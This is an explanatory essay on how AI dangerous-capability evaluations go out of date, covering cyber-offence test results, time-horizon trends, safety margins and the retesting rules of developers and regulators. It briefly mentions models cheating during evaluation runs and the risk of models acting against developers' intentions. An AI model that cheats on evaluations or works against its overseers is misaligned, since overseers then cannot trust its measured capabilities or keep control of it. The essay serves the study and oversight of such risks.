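# How quickly AI capability tests go out of date, and whether nowcasting can keep risk estimates current

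## What a capability test measures, and what changes before the decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and so do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a research nonprofit. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model, who may use it and what protections it needs. Ministers and regulators use them to judge the danger to the public.

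*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind reasons from test scores to safeguards. Its researchers work out how an attacker could cause harm with a model, then write a suite of tasks that stand in for the capabilities the attacker would need. They choose a threshold at which misuse becomes possible and tie it to a score on the tasks. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can make an inability safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe without further protection because it cannot do the harm. If it scores above the threshold, the developer has to add protections, such as monitoring, limits on who gets access, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). The inability case depends on the low score still holding at decision time,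 the date on which someone decides on a release, a safeguard or a policy. A result that no longer describes the system or the risk on that date is a stale evaluation.

Every score applies to a particular version of a model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They report on a model's testing in a document called a system card. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that its results came from the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated, and that some of its tests for catastrophic risk used a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Outside testers may receive different versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes giving external evaluators versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both.

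The score also depends on how testers set the model up. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers put it inside a scaffold, software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated steps. They also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how long it can work. Trying to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. METR's staff try the new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could finish in a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check for runs in which the model cheated. The whole process takes at least one to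 two weeks, and publication can come much later.

### One model from test to policy

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through all of these stages in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to guard against the model damaging the company's own systems. Testing showed a large jump in cyber skill, with the model able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. On 7 April the company announced the model and gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic based this restriction on the test findings rather than on a formal threshold, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it.

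AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published the same month, covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete any of the expert-level challenges before April 2025; Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In cyber ranges, the model must attack a simulated network over many steps, here with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. AISI gave reasons why these results could overstate or understate the model's capabilities. The ranges had no active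 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks could be harder to attack. But scores were still rising at the top of the token budget, so the model might do better with more tokens.

On 15 April two ministers wrote to British business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and that frontier capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. They did not mention the checkpoint, the token budget or the absence of defenders. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, but described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

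By then the result was already going out of date. AISI's next post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, came out on 13 May, according to the journalist Kumail Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In it, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score that had set Mythos Preview apart a month earlier. In June Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the most capable model it had ever trained.

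### Six ways a result can mislead

Several things went out of date in those weeks, and they need different remedies. The table separates problems with one model from problems with the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

| Problem | Situation at decision time | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The testers never saw the model's best performance | One model |
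| Further training | A stronger checkpoint has replaced the tested one | One model |
| Better tools and scaffolds | Users get more out of the same weights | One model |
| Changed safeguards | The same capability is easier or harder to reach | One model |
| Newer models | Another model can do what the tested one could not | The frontier |
| Test ceiling | The tasks are too easy to tell strong models apart | Both |

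If testers elicit a model's capabilities poorly, its score is already too low on the day of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. The paper cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed once testers supply them. Developers can also underestimate their own models. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its work on Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of doing so. Shah and colleagues point out that an attacker may put far more effort into elicitation than the developer's testers did.

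Testers sometimes limit a model on purpose. When AISI tracks progress over time, it uses a simple scaffold and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the cap recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its trend measure. This is a sensible way to compare this year's models with last year's, but it underestimates what an attacker with a big budget could do, and someone who sees the figure out of context may not notice.

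The two Mythos Preview results illustrate the effect of further training. With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, but the later checkpoint also finished a range that the earlier one never did, which is firmer evidence of improvement. AISI concluded that a new iteration of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of the frontier. Because the product's name had stayed the same, readers of the April evaluation had no obvious sign that it described an older checkpoint.

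A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Better prompts, tools and scaffolds are post-training enhancements, meaning any improvements made after a model's initial large training run. Fine-tuning is another, though it does change the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's commitment to prepare the tested version with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. This is good practice, but it covers only what is available on the day of the test. The assessment gave that developer 25% for how it handles such enhancements. One gap it listed was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and can often do better when given more computation.

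Safeguards change the risk a model poses without changing its underlying capability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted customers can use Mythos with fewer blocks. Anthropic states in each part of its system card which of the two it tested. It also changed the blocks between releases. Fable 5.1 stops fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and it lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. A test run without safeguards would give the same result before and after such a change, even though the change affects what an ordinary user can do.

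A test result remains true of the model tested, but once newer models come out it is a poor guide to what attackers can get hold of. Published results may also lag behind the models on sale. In the spring of 2026, METR had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

A test reaches its ceiling when the best models pass nearly everything in it. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap, so the suite could no longer show how much further the model's ability went. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same problem at METR, where the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours of human work, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ceilings can also affect decisions. When a helpful-only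 version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, the company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

The one-model problems and the frontier problem affect different decisions, though people often treat them as the same. A company deciding whether to keep selling an existing model needs to know whether that model, with today's tools and safeguards, can do more than it could when tested. A minister writing to businesses needs to know what the best available model can do, whoever made it. Rapid progress at the frontier therefore matters to the minister even if the company's old model has not improved, but it does not prove that the old model has become more dangerous.

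### Time horizons and the age of an estimate

Frontier progress has a common yardstick, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced it, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

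p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 0.8, at t = h × (1/4)^(1/b), and it is always shorter. Two numbers fix the entire curve, which is why METR (2026) has cautioned that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures.

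AISI expects Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, to succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in AISI's test suite. This 80% horizon of 16 minutes measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually works much faster than a person. A horizon is not a clean boundary between what a model can and cannot do. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the type of task, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight.

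The doubling time is how many months the frontier's horizon takes to double. METR (2026) reports about 7 months in its original data for 2019 to 2025. AISI's figure for cyber tasks was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The two organisations use different tasks, so their figures do not form a single series.

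If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months and is H today, then L months ago it was H divided by 2^(L/d). Anyone still using the estimate from that date understates today's horizon by a factor of 2^(L/d).

| Age of the estimate (L) | d = 8 months | d = 4.7 months | d = 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

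If the frontier was 4 hours six months ago, it would now be about 6.7 hours on the slowest of these doubling times and 10.8 hours on the fastest. L is easy to underestimate. The trend is based on models' release dates, so L starts when the tested model came out and includes the weeks spent on testing, publishing and drafting a policy. Companies also have models that the public has not seen. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

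The calculation describes the frontier, not how much any one released model improves. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps the same weights, scaffold and token budget, a year from now its time horizon will still be 16 minutes. Any gain would have to come from further training or better tools, and researchers would have to measure it separately. A threefold longer horizon also does not mean three times the danger. METR similarly notes that doubling the horizon does not double how much of a job a model can automate.

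There are four main views on what to do about stale evaluations. The first is that a careful test is enough if the developer adds a safety margin for capabilities the model may gain later. The second is that developers should test again, either on a schedule or after a trigger such as further training. The third, a more recent proposal, is nowcasting, which could supply a running estimate of AI capability between tests. Economists use it to estimate the present state of the economy from partial data that arrive before the official figures. The fourth is that safety decisions should not rest on capability estimates at all.

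## The view that a careful test with a safety margin is enough

A developer that expects a model to improve after its test can allow for this in advance. It uses the strongest tools and prompts it knows to get the model's best performance, and it introduces safeguards while the score is still some way below the level it considers dangerous. The safety margin is the gap between the score that triggers safeguards and the dangerous level. As long as later gains are smaller than this margin, the release decision stays sound even after the test result has gone out of date.

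The case for a margin is strongest where a developer cannot undo a release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone who holds them can add tools or fine-tune the model. If a later test reveals a problem, the company cannot take the model back, so it has to build any protection it wants into the original decision. Margins also help with models that stay on the developer's own servers, because withdrawing a product that customers rely on is disruptive. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) expected its margin to make withdrawal unnecessary in most cases where it later found that it had underestimated a model.

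Setting a margin also takes less forecasting than keeping a running estimate of what a model can do each week. The developer needs only a rough idea of how much the model could improve before the next test, so that it can choose a margin those gains are unlikely to exceed.

### How much an enhancement is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a size on them. They reviewed published post-training enhancements and sorted them into five kinds:

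- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something new, such as a web browser or a calculator.
- Prompting enhancements change the text a model receives, for example by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one to submit.
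- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

These techniques improve scores on different tests, and five extra points on a maths test may represent more or less progress than five on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computation would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

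1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computation C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the amount of computation that would bring a model without the enhancement up to p*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, C'/C.

If giving a model a web browser improves its performance as much as training it with five times as much computation would, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

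Davidson and colleagues took their results from other researchers' papers rather than running experiments, and these results often allowed only a lower bound. For example, one paper tested chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On two sets of maths problems, the prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took roughly 9 times as much computation (540/62). The table gives this result and two others from the review.

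| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training computation | Cost of each answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tune a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: prompt a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
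| Verification: a fine-tuned copy of the model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They concluded that developers should test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, under which a developer would restrict a model before it reached the level of capability that worries the developer. Testers could lower the success rate at which they count a task as passed, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. The review gives the example of Anthropic, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met once the model had passed half the tasks.

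### From an expected gain to a margin

Suppose a developer expects that, before its next test, new enhancements will improve a model by as much as using up to 5 times the training computation would. If a model would become dangerous at an amount of training computation T, the developer has to act once a tested model reaches T/5. If it also plans to keep training the model until computation has grown fourfold before testing again, the two factors multiply and it has to act at T/20.

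Testers work with scores, so the developer has to convert the margin into points. On many tests the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. If multiplying computation by G adds D points, then a gain of g is worth

m = D × ln(g) / ln(G)

points. Davidson and colleagues used a relationship of this kind for a maths benchmark on which about 200 times the computation had raised the score from 52% to 72%. On that slope a fivefold gain is worth 20 × ln(5)/ln(200), or about 6 points. If 72% were the dangerous level, the developer would have to act at 66%. Adding the fourfold growth in training widens the margin to about 11 points, and the developer would have to act at 61%.

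This calculation depends on estimating the slope accurately, meaning how much the score rises with extra computation. Where extra computation barely raises the score, a fivefold margin adds almost no points, yet a new tool might still raise the score a lot. Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers and sampled repeatedly, taking the most common answer. A straight-line fit gave it a compute-equivalent gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark. They considered some of their estimates from this method implausibly high and took this to suggest that the straight line was the wrong model. A developer would also have to estimate the slope for the capability of concern, such as planning a cyberattack, with far less data than exists for maths.

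A wide margin can also lead to unnecessary precautions. At T/20, the developer may restrict access to a model, or pause its training, when the model would never come close to being dangerous. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the margin as small as it can justify.

### The margins that companies chose

Anthropic's 2023 policy tracked model growth by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upwards for better training methods. Anthropic committed to testing its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, so that training could safely continue during testing. It would also count a model as dangerous if post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training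 cost could make it so. If a model set off the warning and the necessary security was not in place, Anthropic would pause training.

A sixfold buffer leaves little room for enhancements. If effective compute grew by the full factor of four between tests, only a factor of 1.5 would remain. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed later that year improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Anthropic would already have included the known techniques in its tests, so the remaining margin had to cover only new ones, but a single new technique of ordinary size could have exceeded it.

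OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months after Anthropic's policy, had a shorter interval between tests and no numerical buffer. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, using versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Instead of a buffer, it relied on forecasts, which provide a margin of time only if they are good. Its restrictions would apply when a model reached a risk level or when OpenAI expected it to. In one example, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops developing that model until it has adequate protections.

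Both companies later gave up their numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It explained in a change log, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that testing every three months had pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, that new research could make a specific method outdated, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the size of the buffer with confidence.

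Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a safety margin but no longer put a number on it. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless widely accessible enhancements advanced surprisingly fast. The policy allowed for the possibility that customers would fine-tune the model, or that someone would steal it, in the months after testing. Staff also had to make informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next full round. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that these future effects were very difficult to estimate. If it could not make its case, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This rule partly serves as a margin, because doubt leads to more protection.

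The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has no numerical buffer or effective-compute interval. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and it relies on an overall argument about risk instead of preset test levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it says it may pause in others. A margin gives a developer time to prepare safeguards, but that time is less useful if the developer may proceed without them.

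OpenAI made a similar change. Its earlier rule called for testing at each doubling of effective compute. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a broader rule, under which the company tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its safeguards don't already cover. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and says it takes this uncertainty into account, but it gives no figure for how much margin to add.

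This vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. In the part on analysing risk and setting thresholds, a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 39%. The assessors want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

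Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Outsiders cannot check whether a company's margin is wide enough unless it states this figure, because a company that accepts a one in ten chance of gains overrunning its margin can use a much narrower one than a company that accepts one in a thousand. The scores measure what companies have promised on paper, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

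### Disagreements over the size of the margin

The large gains in the 2023 review were measured on models that are now very weak, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and there are reasons to think some are too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM model inefficiently for its size, which made chain of thought look better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from newer models, they found smaller gains. Researchers also tend to publish the comparisons that make their technique look good. In addition, a developer's test of one of today's reasoning models already includes much of the gain that chain of thought once added.

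The margin may need to be wider for other reasons. Many of the estimates are lower bounds, larger models often gain more than small ones from the same technique, and developers can combine several techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each added technique helps less than the one before, but they had too little data to tell. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 and AISI's tests with larger token budgets are better evidence on this point, because the testers ran the models themselves.

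A margin also has to cover a period of time, but the 2023 figures describe individual techniques. A developer may know that a web browser gives a 13-fold gain without knowing how many such improvements will arrive in the next six months. In a forecast for SaferAI, Eli Lifland, Joel Becker and Siméon Campos extended the review to estimate how fast compute-equivalent gains grow. They called their estimates very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well enhancements combine, and on tests of dangerous capabilities in particular. Without such experiments, a developer that picks a factor of 5 for the next six months is making an educated guess.

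Any single factor will also be wrong for some capabilities, because most enhancements help with some tasks and not others. Toolformer had a gain of more than 20 on factual questions and none on translation, even though the model had a translation tool. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, and no gain on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues considered the 3,900 figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on that kind of rating.

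A supporter of margins can reply that developers should set a separate one for each danger, using enhancements aimed at that danger. This was the purpose of OpenAI's plan to fine-tune a version of its model for each type of misuse. This approach works well for abilities that a model already has to some degree, but not for those it gets only from its tools. One research team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that the system could plan and carry out chemical syntheses. No amount of extra training would let a model without equipment do that, so C' does not exist and the compute-equivalent gain has no meaning. Testers can attach the equipment that exists today, but a margin expressed as a multiple of computation cannot cover equipment that someone connects next year.

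The cost of enhancing models is less certain than the 2023 figures suggest. Fine-tuning usually took under 1% of the original training computation, but Davidson and colleagues did not count labour. One technique relied on people to judge 800,000 individual steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. The figures also predate reasoning models and don't cover what developers spent on post-training in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning had let it release better models more often and could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. This is consistent with enhancement being cheap, but OpenAI gave no spending figures.

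Cost determines who can improve a model. If the big gains are expensive, they will come mostly from the developer, which knows when it has made one and can test again. The margin then has to cover only the cheaper improvements that customers, attackers and hobbyists can make. Anthropic's 1% rule set a limit of this kind, and it would have left out some powerful techniques. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers took about 10% of the original computation and was worth a factor of more than 67 on maths benchmarks. A criminal group probably could not afford that, but a government that had stolen the weights might.

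Even a well-chosen margin depends on how well the test elicits the model's capabilities, and no company has a rule for how much elicitation is enough. Since giving up the 1% rule, Anthropic has required its testers to match the effort it expects from attackers. OpenAI calls for the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Both standards are sensible, but neither sets a point at which testers can stop. Any shortfall in elicitation reduces the margin. If a developer has a sixfold margin and its testers have missed a technique worth a factor of 3, then, without the developer knowing, only a factor of 2 is left for everything that happens later.

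Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers could rely less on the safety margin by monitoring how customers use and modify a model and blocking enhancements that look dangerous. A company can do this only while the model stays on its own servers. Once the weights are published or stolen, the company cannot see the improvements others make, so the margin it chose at release has to cover all of them.

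## The view that models must be tested again on a schedule or after a trigger

A safety margin depends on a guess about future improvements. If developers cannot make that guess reliably, they have to retest the model instead, at set intervals or whenever something happens that could change the result.

Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt the guess. In a review of its first year under the 2023 policy, Anthropic found that its teams had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

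A new test measures what a model can do now instead of predicting it. If customers have combined five new techniques since the model's release, testers can apply the same five and observe the result without working out how the gains add up. Reassessment can also uncover problems unrelated to capability. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and a wider margin on a capability score would not have revealed it.

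Retesting is most useful for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or restrict access the same day.

### What the rules require

How well a rule keeps evidence current depends on what starts a new assessment, how old the evidence may get, and who checks it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes models and safeguards as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The report covers every model available to the public on that date, as well as internal models that Anthropic has determined pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports.

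Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis between reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of automating research, or of acting against its developers' intentions where the stakes are high. After such a finding, it has 30 days to publish.

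The description in a Risk Report can still be about seven months old before it is replaced, if the report comes out 30 days after its coverage date and the next one follows six months later. At the doubling times given earlier (4.2 to 8 months), the frontier's time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 over seven months. If Anthropic published every three months, the description would be at most four months old and the factor would be 1.4 to 1.9. The separate analyses and the system cards that accompany new releases provide some updates between reports.

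Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026. It said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is easier if staff don't have to add last-minute developments. It soon used the full allowance, publishing its August report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. He was otherwise fairly positive, partly because the report disclosed a model that Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered that model.

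The coverage date also doesn't show how old the tests are. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current ones. This may well be reasonable, but it means that some of the evidence in a new report can be old.

The European Union comes closest to a fixed limit on how old a test can be. Companies can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each model that could cause large-scale harm. The report must state the conditions under which their argument for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

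Signatories must update this report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its argument. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools, more computation at the time of use, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. If signatories are making the change themselves, they must finish the new assessment before releasing it. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip this update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

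California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, ties assessment mainly to releases. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models used inside the company, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The law does not limit the age of the underlying tests or require an outside audit, though developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

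OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave more to their own judgement. Under the 2025 rule described earlier, OpenAI decides which deployments need testing. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a target of testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions replaced these numbers with an intention to test the most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Google DeepMind also builds in a margin by setting the alert threshold on each test low enough to give a warning before a model could reach a dangerous level between one test and the next.

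| Rule | What starts a new assessment | Limit on age | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last report, a much more capable release, or a much riskier internal model | Coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so about seven months by the next report | Chief executive and a designated officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A change that undermines the earlier argument, or six months for the most capable models | Six months, with exceptions | The Commission's AI Office |
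| California's SB 53 (2026) | A new or substantially modified model; usually three months for internal use | None for the tests | State emergency office receives summaries; attorney general enforces |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A deployment that could plausibly reach an uncovered threshold | No fixed limit | Internal advisory group and leadership |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | "Regular" tests, or a possible exceptional jump | No fixed limit | Google's internal governance bodies |

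All these rules apply to a developer's own models, so a minister concerned with the frontier still has to combine reports from several companies, each describing models as of a different date.

### Schedules, triggers and their weaknesses

A trigger works only if someone notices that it has been met. Anthropic's extra analyses depend on the company's own judgment that a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier, and it needs some evidence of the model's ability before it can decide whether to gather more. Developers also cannot easily see some changes, such as an outside programmer building a better scaffold for a model that has been on sale for months.

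Companies can also redefine a trigger. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and gave its reasons both times. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He thinks rules can sometimes be loosened, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them while a decision is pending.

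A schedule avoids these difficulties because it requires tests whether or not anyone has noticed a change. But a deadline can make the tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and reported that the extra days had produced better elicitation. The same review found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, or generating several answers and keeping the best. A company could meet every deadline with tests like these and still have a poor idea of what its models can do. Anthropic then lengthened the interval, accepting that its evidence would be older in order to improve its quality.

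Testing both on a schedule and after triggers seems better than either alone. The developer tests after any change it knows about, and scheduled tests catch the changes it missed. The EU Code uses both, but its scheduled tests are less protective because unchanged models are exempt. An outsider's new scaffold may make an old model more useful to an attacker even though the developer has changed nothing. The Code's broader duty to update covers such a development only if the company learns of it and considers it serious.

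Outside review also takes time. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic determined it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, though it still did not consider its newest release to have done so. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement applies yet. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report.

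METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports anyway, by agreement with Anthropic. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR published the review on 8 May, it expected Anthropic to change the public report, so the review had done some good. But Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier.

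The delay was longer for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after 113 days. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By the time the public learned of this possible missed warning, Claude Mythos 5.1 had been out for two months, and Mythos 5.2 arrived four days later.

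### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

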